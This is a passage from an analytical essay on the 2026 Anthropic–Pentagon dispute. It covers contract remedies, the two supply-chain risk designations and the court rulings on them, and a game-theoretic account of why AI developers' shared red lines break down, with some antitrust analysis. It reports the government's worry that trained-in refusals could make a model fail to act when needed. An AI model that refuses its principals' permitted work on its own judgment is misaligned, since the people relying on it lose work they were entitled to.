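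The developer has no matching right to walk away. Ordinary federal contracts require it to keep working while a dispute is unresolved. A serious breach by the government can excuse the developer from that duty, but if it stops work because of a leak and a judge later finds no breach, the developer is in default. The repeated game relies on the developer's threat to leave, which is weak under such a contract until renewal.

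Even if the developer brings a claim with good evidence, the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the government, can award money but generally cannot order an agency to stop doing something. Other federal courts can issue such orders, but they usually refuse when the claim is really about a contract. The award would be modest, since a court tries to put the supplier where it would have been if the government had kept its word. If the Department had kept a promise not to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would have earned the same fees. The people profiled suffer the harm, but they are not parties to the contract. The two sides could agree in advance on a sum for each breach, say $50 million, but a court would enforce it only if it were a reasonable estimate of the developer's loss and not a penalty.

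Secrecy can end a case before a judge reaches any of these questions. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim for a Civil War spy's unpaid wages because a trial would have exposed the secret arrangement. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) is closer to a dispute over military software. The Navy had hired two companies to build a stealth aircraft, cancelled the contract in 1991 because they were late, and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the government had withheld what it already knew about stealth technology. No court could test that defence without revealing military secrets, so the Supreme Court let neither the Navy recover its payments nor the companies collect what they thought the Navy owed them. A developer that already had its fees might accept such a result, but the ruling would not stop any surveillance.

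The state can also undo its own promise by changing the law. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable as a contracting party when it obstructs a contract through a public and general act. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, but a federal embargo on silk freight delayed delivery while the price fell. He recovered nothing because the embargo covered silk shipments in general.

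*United States v. Winstar* (1996) limits this doctrine. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count "goodwill", roughly the amount by which a failed bank's debts exceeded its assets, towards their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized some of the banks for having too little capital. The Supreme Court held the government liable for damages. The main opinion reasoned that the regulators had promised that the government would bear the cost if Congress changed the rules, not that Congress would leave them unchanged. It added that the government could not use a general law as a defence when much of that law's effect was to release the government from its own contracts.

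*Winstar* would help a developer less than it helped the banks. OpenAI maintains that its contract holds the Department to surveillance law as it stood at signing. If the full text does so and Congress later permits more surveillance, OpenAI could perhaps claim damages when the Department relied on the new law, but it could not stop the Department from doing so. The banks could also point to lost capital, and in some cases a lost business, whereas OpenAI would again struggle to show a financial loss.

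### Two designations under two statutes

When the state punishes a refusal, the developer's loss is much easier to show, and a court can order the state to stop. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who criticised the county commissioners. Although the county did not need a reason to end the contract, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech can forbid a government to drop a contractor because of what he says. The haulier's right came from the Constitution, so it did not depend on any promise in the contract.

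Anthropic's grievances went beyond a lost contract. On 3 March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. These designations were in addition to the President's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2011 | 2018 |
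| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| First court to hear a challenge | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome so far | Judge Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

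Congress passed the older law because it worried that foreign attackers could plant malicious code in equipment from global suppliers. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), sends a company directly to the D.C. Circuit, where it has 60 days to file. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts at once over essentially the same dispute.

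### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February and left the Department free to do anything it could lawfully have done that day, including switching to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force until she gave final judgment on 27 August.

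The main claim was retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that Anthropic's statements were part of a contract negotiation and so not protected. Lin rejected this because the company was discussing limits on the government's use of AI, a matter of public concern. She relied on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Michael's memorandum, for instance, said that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

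The burden then moved to the government to show that it would have taken the same steps against a company that refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin found that it had not shown this. The two restrictions had been in place throughout the Department's use of Claude, while it praised the product and granted security clearances. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The government also told the court that it feared a hidden change to the model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed on 27 February, which undercut the argument that its refusal to sign caused the punishment.

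Michael kept negotiating after the break, and the government cited this as proof that speech was not the issue. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin disagreed with the government, reasoning that an official who believed a supplier might sabotage weapons systems would hardly be trying to close a deal with it. She inferred that the Department was willing to make a private deal after a public punishment. In April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on a new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

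Anthropic also won on other grounds. The Fifth Amendment entitled it to notice and a chance to reply before the designation, and a reply could have corrected the false belief that the company could switch off a running model. The designation also failed under § 3252, which Lin read as applying to covert acts, not to a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The Secretary had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none was available. The Department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, produced the assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

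The government no longer defended the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute allowed the ban and asked the court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin still ruled against the ban because Hegseth had never withdrawn it. Anthropic lost only its separate argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

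Lin set aside the designation and the ban and granted a permanent injunction, which also covers the President's order. The ruling does not require the Department to buy Claude, keep an existing contract or accept either red line. Lin observed that the Department could enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. This kind of punishment would be hard to police, because a contractor that lost a bid this way would rarely be able to prove why.

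### The D.C. Circuit's stay order and ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case was pending. In their order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. According to the text of the order, they compared the harm on each side and thought it worse to make the military keep an "unwanted vendor" during a war than to let one company lose money. They accepted that Anthropic would probably be unable to recover that money even if it won. But they also noted signs that the refusal had been good for business, such as Amodei's remark to staff that Claude was second in the App Store.

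On 25 September, the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", must also mean something done in bad faith. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas gave "manipulate" its plain meaning, under which a supplier manipulates a product when it trains the product not to do certain tasks, whatever its reasons. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, and some of them had stopped government users from getting work done. The Department could therefore reasonably worry, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him, that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed.

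The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that in an emergency it was enough to give notice promptly after the decision, and pointed to the war in Iran, which began within days of the break. On the free speech claim, it accepted that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and suffered harm, but found that the Department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

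Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her objection is strong because every supplier decides how its product works. If that counts as manipulation, nearly every supplier of information technology is a possible risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the reasoning would also reach a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills. The statute also requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the law firm reports that the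 majority quickly rejected Anthropic's arguments on milder measures. If courts read the definition broadly and check the other findings lightly, the statute does little to restrain a Secretary who is annoyed with a supplier.

### How both outcomes can stand

The two rulings concern different orders under differently worded laws, and neither court can overrule the other. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit only had to find that it was a person who might manipulate a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* therefore advises contractors to treat the § 4713 order as binding despite Anthropic's win in California.

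A company that writes targeting software for the Department cannot use Claude in that work, but it can use Claude in work for a bank. The Treasury can buy Claude. Some cases are unclear, such as a defence contractor that uses Claude for its own payroll, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects these to depend on the facts.

The findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same failed negotiation, yet one court found that he was punishing speech and the other that he was reacting to a refused contract term. The contract finding is most persuasive for the narrowest measure, because the Department wanted models without usage limits and would probably have kept Claude out of its own systems even if Amodei had said nothing in public. The speech finding is most persuasive for the widest measures, because a refused contract term does not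 explain why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the Army could not buy anything from Anthropic.

The conflict may not last. Anthropic's petition of 13 October for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, raises four questions:

- whether the majority's reading turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers almost every government contractor;
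- whether the Secretary could skip the law's requirements of notice and a chance to respond;
- whether the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process;
- whether the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

A recent case bears on the third question. In August the same court had ruled for Hesai, which the Department had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision and read it as requiring the government to give notice and a chance to reply before it applies such a label, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. Hesai's victory was limited, however, because the court sent the matter back to the Department without removing the label.

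The government responded to the petition for rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reported. That argument matters because the full court normally rehears cases only to resolve conflicts in its own decisions or to decide questions of exceptional importance. Morse predicts a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The petition was still pending on 20 November.

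### A supplier the state cannot rely on

The government's best argument is that a commander needs to know a system will work, and a supplier with strong views about its use may have trained in a refusal that nobody has found. This argument holds even if Anthropic is not malicious. Lawfare reports that the government told Lin that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. Lawfare's early analysis argued that the ban had serious legal problems, but even it accepted that Claude raised real questions of reliability. A judge who ordered the Department to keep using a model it distrusted would be taking responsibility for the model's reliability, which judges cannot test.

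Anthropic never asked for such an order. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government can choose not to buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs. The government countered that Claude was also inside products that other companies sold to the Department, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove it. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The Department could also have required in each new contract that the supplier not use Claude for its work.

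This argument justifies excluding the company from the Department's supply chain, and the surviving designation does little more than that. According to the order of 8 April, contractors could still use Claude for other customers. But the designation also labels the company a danger to national security, which can deter customers with no connection to the military. A state that only wanted a dependable supplier would not need to apply that label.

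### What the protection was worth

The quick injunction probably spared Anthropic large losses. The company estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the following months, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was in force by then.

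The judgment allowed contractors to return to Claude, but it came too late to recover some of the business. Mondaq describes companies that had already certified that they did not use Claude, rebuilt their tools around other models and signed with new suppliers. According to MeriTalk, the Department had completed about two-thirds of its own move away from Claude by June. No injunction covered the § 4713 designation, which was in force for more than six months before the D.C. Circuit upheld it.

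An example with invented numbers shows how much this kind of protection helps a developer refuse a demand. Suppose the state punishes a refusal in a way that costs the developer 10 a month for two years, a total of 240. A court has a 50% chance of ending the punishment after six months, but the developer cannot recover its losses up to then. The expected cost is the average of 60 and 240, which is 150. A developer willing to lose up to 170 to keep its red line would therefore refuse, but would give in if there were no courts. A ruling after one month would reduce the expected cost only to 125, while a 90% chance of winning, still after six months, would reduce it to 78. These figures assume that the developer can survive until the ruling, and a firm with only three months of cash would gain nothing from winning after six.

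If the state punishes a developer and loses in court, it has to stop, but it pays no damages for the months before the ruling, and the officials responsible usually pay nothing. A Secretary who expects to lose may still find six months of punishment useful, particularly if other suppliers are watching.

None of this litigation enforced the limits on use. Nobody asked either court to decide whether the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had no evidence to support such a claim. In the repeated game, the courts reduced what a developer might lose by refusing the state, but they did not make a breach more likely to be detected or stop the state from switching to a rival.

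The suits also protected only the company that brought them. Lin thought the government had made a public example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and defence contractors. A developer that accepted the Department's terms to avoid the same treatment has not been designated, so it would have little to sue over.

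## Why developers' common positions break, and what holds them

If one developer refuses the state on its own, its rivals can take its place. Foreign merchants in medieval Europe faced a similar problem with the rulers of the cities where they traded. A ruler who wanted their business would promise to protect them, but once they arrived he could seize their goods or let a mob do so. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds made such promises believable because a guild could organise a boycott and make its members observe it.

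### How guilds restrained a ruler

One merchant's boycott failed because a busy city lost almost nothing when he stayed away. Greif worked through the reasoning again in a later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. A ruler taxes the goods that pass through his city and spends part of the money on protecting merchants. Each additional merchant increases total trade until the market is full, and after that he only takes business from the others. At that point, the ruler can cheat one merchant, save the cost of protecting him and collect almost the same tax next year. Even if ten friends leave with the victim, the ruler loses very little.

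If everybody leaves, the ruler loses the tax on all the trade. Suppose that on each unit of trade the tax is τ and protection costs c, and that a ruler who cheats a tenth of the merchants runs at least a 10% risk that the guild will find out and call a general boycott. He then keeps his promise if

c ≤ δ(τ − c)/(1 − δ)

where δ is again the weight he gives to next year. With δ = 0.8, a tax of 10 and protection costs of 4 on every 100 of goods, cheating saves him 4 and a permanent boycott costs him 24.

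The more effective a boycott is, the more profitable it becomes to break. When few merchants come, each one matters more to the ruler, who can offer a boycott-breaker unusually good terms. The merchant can believe the offer because the ruler would now lose more if the merchant left.

Guilds therefore punished their own members. In many towns the guild controlled valuable privileges, such as the sole right to sell at retail or freedom from tolls, and a member who traded with a city under embargo could lose them. Flemish rules of 1240 barred such a merchant from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and fined anyone who ignored this exclusion. Genoa took its embargo on the Persian city of Tabriz so seriously that a father had to explain to the board of overseas trade why his son, a sick merchant, had travelled home through the city in 1343. The board acquitted the son because he had carried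 no merchandise.

The experience of German merchants in Bruges shows why a coalition needs to be able to discipline its members. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most other foreign traders moved their business to a nearby town. Bruges promised better treatment, and they came back two years later. The city then kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans, whose office in Bruges had no power over merchants back in Germany. The German towns soon acquired that power. When Bremen refused to join an embargo on Norway in 1284, the other towns expelled its merchants from every German trading office abroad. The Germans boycotted Bruges alone from 1307 to 1309, and the city then respected their rights for decades. In 1358 they boycotted it again and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant who disobeyed. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges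 to break ranks, but Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) disputes part of this explanation. In its version of the model, a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not need to punish members. The German towns did punish members, as when they expelled Bremen, but this does not show that they needed to.

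Anthropic cannot expel OpenAI from anything that OpenAI needs, and no group of developers can stop a newcomer from training a model. Developers also need a more complete boycott than the Hanseatic merchants did. A merchant could bring only what his ships would carry, so the embargo of 1358 succeeded even though Kampen, a town outside the League, accepted Bruges's offer. But a developer can copy its model onto as many servers as the state can provide, so one willing supplier with a good enough model may be all the state needs.

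The guilds' power also lay outside the ruler's territory. Bruges could not abolish a council of German towns, but the American government makes the laws under which American developers would have to organise. Merchants also knew when they had been robbed, while developers may never learn that the state has crossed their red line.

Powerful rulers nevertheless often helped foreign merchants to organise, and gave them the right to hold assemblies and elect their own consuls. According to Greif, they did this because they wanted trade, which would not come until merchants felt safe. The closest equivalent in 2026 was a working group of developers, cloud companies and officials that, according to OpenAI, the Department planned to convene. The group would give the companies a place to talk, but OpenAI did not describe it as having any power to withhold anything from the state.

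### Three firms and one contract

A small game with invented numbers shows how a common position can fail even when every firm wants it to succeed. Three developers each decide whether to sign the state's terms or refuse. If all refuse, the state gives way and each firm gets 8. A firm that signs alone gets 10 because it wins the whole contract. If two sign, they share the contract and get 8 each. If all three sign, each gets 6 because they have all given up their limits and still have to compete. A firm that refuses while any other firm signs gets 3.

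| Number of other firms that sign | This firm refuses | This firm signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 |
| One | 3 | 8 |
| Two | 3 | 6 |

Each firm does better by signing, whatever the others do, so in a single round all three sign and get 6 each, although they would have got 8 each by refusing together. Public statements of solidarity don't change this, because a firm that believes the others will refuse still gains 2 by signing.

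If the firms face the same choice every year, they can protect the common position with a threat: they refuse as long as everyone has refused, and if anybody signs, they all sign from then on. A firm that keeps refusing gets 8 a year. One that breaks ranks gets 10 this year and 6 afterwards. Refusing is at least as good when

8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 8 ≥ 10 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The gain of 2 today then does not outweigh the loss of 2 in every later year.

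A large company with secure finances can easily meet that condition, but the condition assumes that the others can respond within a year. If they need two years to get a model onto classified networks, the first signer gets 10 for two years instead of one, and δ has to be at least 0.71. The condition also assumes that every firm cares about the limits. If one of them gets only 6 from a joint refusal, because it would rather have the sales than the limits, no amount of patience will keep it in the group.

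Carrying out the threat would also give the state everything it wanted, because developers would punish a defector by signing the state's terms themselves. The German towns, by contrast, could hurt Bremen without helping Norway. A developer whose chief executive calls a red line a matter of conscience also cannot very credibly threaten to abandon it because a rival did. If it keeps refusing, the rival has less to fear from defecting.

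### Winning over one firm

Now suppose that staff resign and customers leave when a firm signs alone, so a lone signer gets 7 instead of 10, and two signers get 6.5 each. If each firm expects the others to refuse, none wants to sign, and the common position holds even in a single round. But if each firm expects the others to sign, it signs too, because it would get only 3 by refusing.

The state can exploit this by offering one firm a bonus of just over 1 for signing, whatever the others do.

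| Number of other firms that sign | This firm refuses | It signs without the bonus | It signs with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | Just over 8 |
| One | 3 | 6.5 | Just over 7.5 |
| Two | 3 | 6 | Just over 7 |

The chosen firm now does better by signing, whatever the other two do. The other two can predict that it will sign. Each would then get 3 by refusing and at least 6 by signing, so they sign too, without a bonus. The state has spent slightly more than 1, and the firms' combined earnings have fallen from 24 to about 19. Even the firm with the bonus ends up worse off than if all three had refused.

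This firm might hesitate if it had to sign first, in public, and foresaw that the others would follow. It would then expect 6 plus the bonus if it signed, and 8 if it refused and the others stayed firm, so it would ask for a bonus of just over 2. The state would still pay less than if it offered every firm the same bonus, which would cost about 3.

Segal (2003) studied this kind of bargaining between one buyer or employer and many others in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, including what changes if everyone must receive the same offer. Halac (2024) explains in *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture on this research, that when each person's cooperation makes the others more willing to cooperate, the cheapest reliable scheme pays people different amounts even if they are identical. One person must be paid enough to cooperate alone, and each later person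 needs less because others have already joined.

If the participants differ in size, it can be cheaper to start with the large ones. In one of Halac's examples, a firm needs 30 units of capital from two investors, one with 20 units and the other with 10, who could earn 10% elsewhere. The project's chance of success is the share of the 30 units that is invested. To make the large investor willing to invest alone, the firm has to promise it 15%. It then has to promise the small investor only 10%, for a total cost of 4 units. If the firm starts with the small investor, it has to promise that investor 30% and the large one 10%, for a total cost of 5 units.

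Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, apply similar reasoning to labour law, imperialism and other conflicts in which an outsider gains from keeping a group divided. They discuss penalties and the sabotage of communication as well as bribes. In the three-firm game, a threat to take just over 1 from one firm if it refuses works as well as the bonus, and the state never has to carry out the threat if the firm gives in.

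The other firms have to know about the offer, though. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that dividing a group this way can work when offers are public, but not when they are private and a firm that gets an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about what the others were offered. So a state that has won over one developer has a reason to announce it, as the senior official did in mid-February 2026 by telling Axios that one of Anthropic's rivals had already agreed.

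### The deals of 2026

xAI was the first to accept. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* says that by 25 February it had reportedly agreed to let the Department use Grok in classified settings without restrictions. Anthropic's position still held because officials did not yet have a replacement for Claude. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reported that Grok was not regarded as a full alternative.

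On the evening of 26 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry" and that the company had the same main red lines as Anthropic. News of the memo came out on the 27th, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Axios thought the search for a replacement could become much harder if Google followed. But Altman also said in the memo that he would seek his own deal, and OpenAI reached one on the 27th.

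Google confirmed its classified deal at the end of April, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported on 4 May that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. Google was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic at the time, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, but this did not lead it to refuse as Anthropic had.

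The second version of the game, in which signing alone is unpopular, fits these events better than the first. OpenAI's deal led to dissent among its staff, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott. Two months later, Google accepted limits that legal experts consider weaker, and it attracted much less attention, even inside the company. A Google researcher told Nolan that the company seemed to hope people had moved on and would accept such deals as "the new normal". Signing apparently provoked less opposition as more developers did it, and the designation of Anthropic made the penalty for refusing look larger.

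The order of the deals also resembles the schemes that Halac describes. OpenAI, an important early signer, got more control over its safeguards than Google seems to have got later. This does not prove that the Department planned it, because OpenAI may have bargained harder or Google may have cared less about the terms. xAI fits the pattern poorly, since it signed first and apparently asked for nothing. It looks more like the firm in the first game that never wanted the limits. It had never joined the coalition, so the Department did not need to offer it concessions to leave.

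I doubt that OpenAI had joined a coalition. In his memo, Altman expressed a shared view but did not promise to refuse a contract. For the purposes of the game, the developers had a common position for about a day, and only Anthropic had given up anything to support it.

### What OpenAI was trying to do

OpenAI said it made the deal because the American military needed strong models as potential adversaries adopted AI, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Department and the developers. It asked the Department to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation. It denied accepting what Anthropic had refused, because it believed running its own safeguards in the cloud protected the red lines better than Anthropic's original contract had.

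Before OpenAI's deal, Just Security argued that any developer that took Anthropic's place would show that its safety commitments were marketing slogans. Only a few frontier models were available, which gave the developers leverage only if they acted together. After the deal, critics inside and outside OpenAI accused it of opportunism. Altman later apologised publicly for what Nolan quotes as a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, and OpenAI negotiated additional wording on surveillance.

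OpenAI's account of its motives is partly believable. It opposed the designation and asked for equal terms for its rivals, which a company that only wanted Anthropic's business would have had little reason to do. However, it had to revise the contract within days, which suggests that it hurried to sign. Signing also weakened Anthropic, whatever OpenAI intended, because the Department could now expect a serious replacement.

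The request for equal terms could have strengthened the developers if it had come earlier. In the three-firm game, a state that must offer every firm the same terms has to pay all three bonuses, so dividing the firms costs it three times as much. Once OpenAI had signed, the request mostly made it easier for other developers to sign too. It might still have helped the developers if the Department had extended OpenAI's safeguards to all of them, but Google's reported terms suggest that the Department did not.

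### Employees as enforcers

A developer's employees can punish it even though other developers cannot. If enough researchers would resign over a contract, the contract is worth less to the company. In the game, this is one way the lone signer's payoff can drop from 10 to 7, which lets a joint refusal hold without any threat between the firms.

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, then a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Roughly 4,000 signed a petition, according to The Next Web, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes the episode as a setback for the Pentagon's development of military AI.

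But Palantir took over the work, so the protesters had kept Google out of Maven without stopping the project. The original contract was worth a few million dollars, and The Next Web puts the later growth of Palantir's Maven business at $13 billion. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

The letters of February 2026 were an attempt to solve this problem by involving several companies at once. In one, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their executives to put aside their differences and "stand together" against the Department's demands. In the other, unions and activist groups at Google, Amazon and Microsoft asked their companies to refuse similar terms and to disclose more about their work for immigration agencies. According to Bloomberg Government, the retired general who had directed Maven expressed sympathy for Anthropic and warned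 that no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. OpenAI signed that week, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed within about two months.

Google's employees tried again in April. More than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work, arguing that Google could not see what happened on classified networks. About a third signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. Google confirmed its deal the next day. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as the 2018 letter. By then Google had also told its staff that it worked "proudly" with the military.

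Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that employees had lost influence partly because layoffs had made them more afraid for their jobs and managers hoped that AI might replace some engineers. She said Google had also made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In Posner and colleagues' terms, this would be dividing a group by cutting its communications, whatever Google's reasons were. Another likely cause is that rivals had already signed. Google gave up a small contract in 2018, but refusing in 2026 would have risked a wider conflict with the government and left the work to OpenAI and xAI.

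A company can also divide its own employees. Suppose ten leading researchers say they will resign together. The company can offer two of them large bonuses to stay, and the other eight then have to decide whether resigning would still achieve anything. To avoid this, employees need either large numbers or a few people whom the company could not easily replace or pay to stay.

Their protests had some effect. The new wording on surveillance followed a backlash from OpenAI's staff and the public. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although it had advanced in the competition. Its official reason was a lack of resources. Google refused much more quietly than Anthropic did, and there is no report that the Department punished it. But the contest was for one weapons project that Google could identify in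 advance. The classified contract covers uses that Google may never hear about, so an ethics review has nothing specific to reject.

### How fast the state can replace a supplier

A common position is most valuable to the developers while the state has no alternative. The removal of Claude took about seven months, which is a rough estimate of how long that period lasts. The Department had some help that a state facing a joint refusal would lack, because OpenAI, Google and xAI all wanted the work. The Department could also keep running its existing copy of Claude in the meantime.

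The argument in Just Security that scarcity gave the developers collective leverage is right, but the leverage was temporary. If OpenAI and Google had held out with Anthropic, the Department would probably have had to choose between using Grok, using an ageing Claude and accepting the developers' limits. A delay of a few months might not have made it accept the limits, because it could have used the time to improve Grok or find another supplier. It could also have tried to compel one of the three developers under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened to do with Anthropic.

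Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the effect of even a complete boycott. Once a customer has a copy, the developer cannot withdraw it, see the prompts or stop the customer from training out refusals. Google released one, Gemma 4, under a permissive licence a few weeks before its classified deal, The Next Web reported. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. The strongest were Chinese, which gives the Department a reason for caution, but American ones were not hopelessly far behind.

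In the repeated game between a state and one developer, published open weights set a minimum for p, the yearly value the state gets after a break. A coalition can lower p by removing rival suppliers, but the state can still use weights that somebody has already published. Suppose the best closed model is worth 10 a year to the state and an open one is worth 9. With the other values used earlier (b = 13 and δ = 0.8), even a coalition of every closed developer would have to detect three in four breaches to make the state's promise credible.

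A state that worries about depending on its suppliers can make them even easier to replace. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state own the software that distributes tasks, applies restrictions and keeps logs, and convert every model's answers into a common format so that it can exchange one model for another. The test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The proposal is conceptual and the paper reports no experiment, but the Department was already moving in that direction.

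A design that lets the state switch between developers protects it if one refuses, but not if all of them refuse together. For the state, this makes a coalition more objectionable than a single supplier that refuses. When Anthropic refused, an elected government could still buy from someone else. If every capable developer had refused the same lawful use, a few private companies would in effect have decided what the armed forces could do, and voters could not have removed them. The developers' best answer is that Congress could still overrule them by law, and that nobody is obliged to build whatever a government may lawfully want.

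### The antitrust limit

American competition law makes it risky for developers to turn a common position into an agreement. The leading case also involved a boycott of a government. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., earned most of their income by defending poor people in criminal cases, for which the city paid $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. They agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and on 6 September about 90% of the lawyers who regularly took such cases stopped taking them. Within ten days, senior figures in the justice system thought the system was close to collapse. The city raised the fee to $35 an hour, and the lawyers went back to work.

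The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought a case against the lawyers over their boycott. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal in itself, so the Commission did not have to prove that the lawyers had the power to control prices. The lawyers argued that better pay would give poor defendants better representation, but the Court held that a good social purpose did not make the agreement lawful.

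The lawyers also relied on the right to petition the government. Competitors may campaign together for a new law, even one that would hurt their rivals. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished such campaigning from withholding services until the government agrees to pay more. The lawyers could not use an earlier decision protecting a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi either, because they wanted an economic advantage for themselves. The Court refused to make an exception for boycotts that express a political message, since every joint refusal to deal expresses something.

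An agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google not to supply the Department without the two red lines would resemble this boycott, because competitors would be jointly refusing to sell to a government until it accepted their terms. They would have a better defence than the lawyers, since they would be asking for limits that protect other people rather than for more money. But the agreement would also assure each company that the others would not take its business, and a court could treat that as an economic advantage.

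Two other Supreme Court decisions suggest that a safety argument would not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists who jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers argued that insurers might misread them and deny necessary treatment. The Court rejected both defences. In the dentists' case, it examined the agreement's effects instead of condemning it automatically, and developers could hope for the same treatment because they would not be fixing a price. No court has ruled on such an agreement between AI developers.

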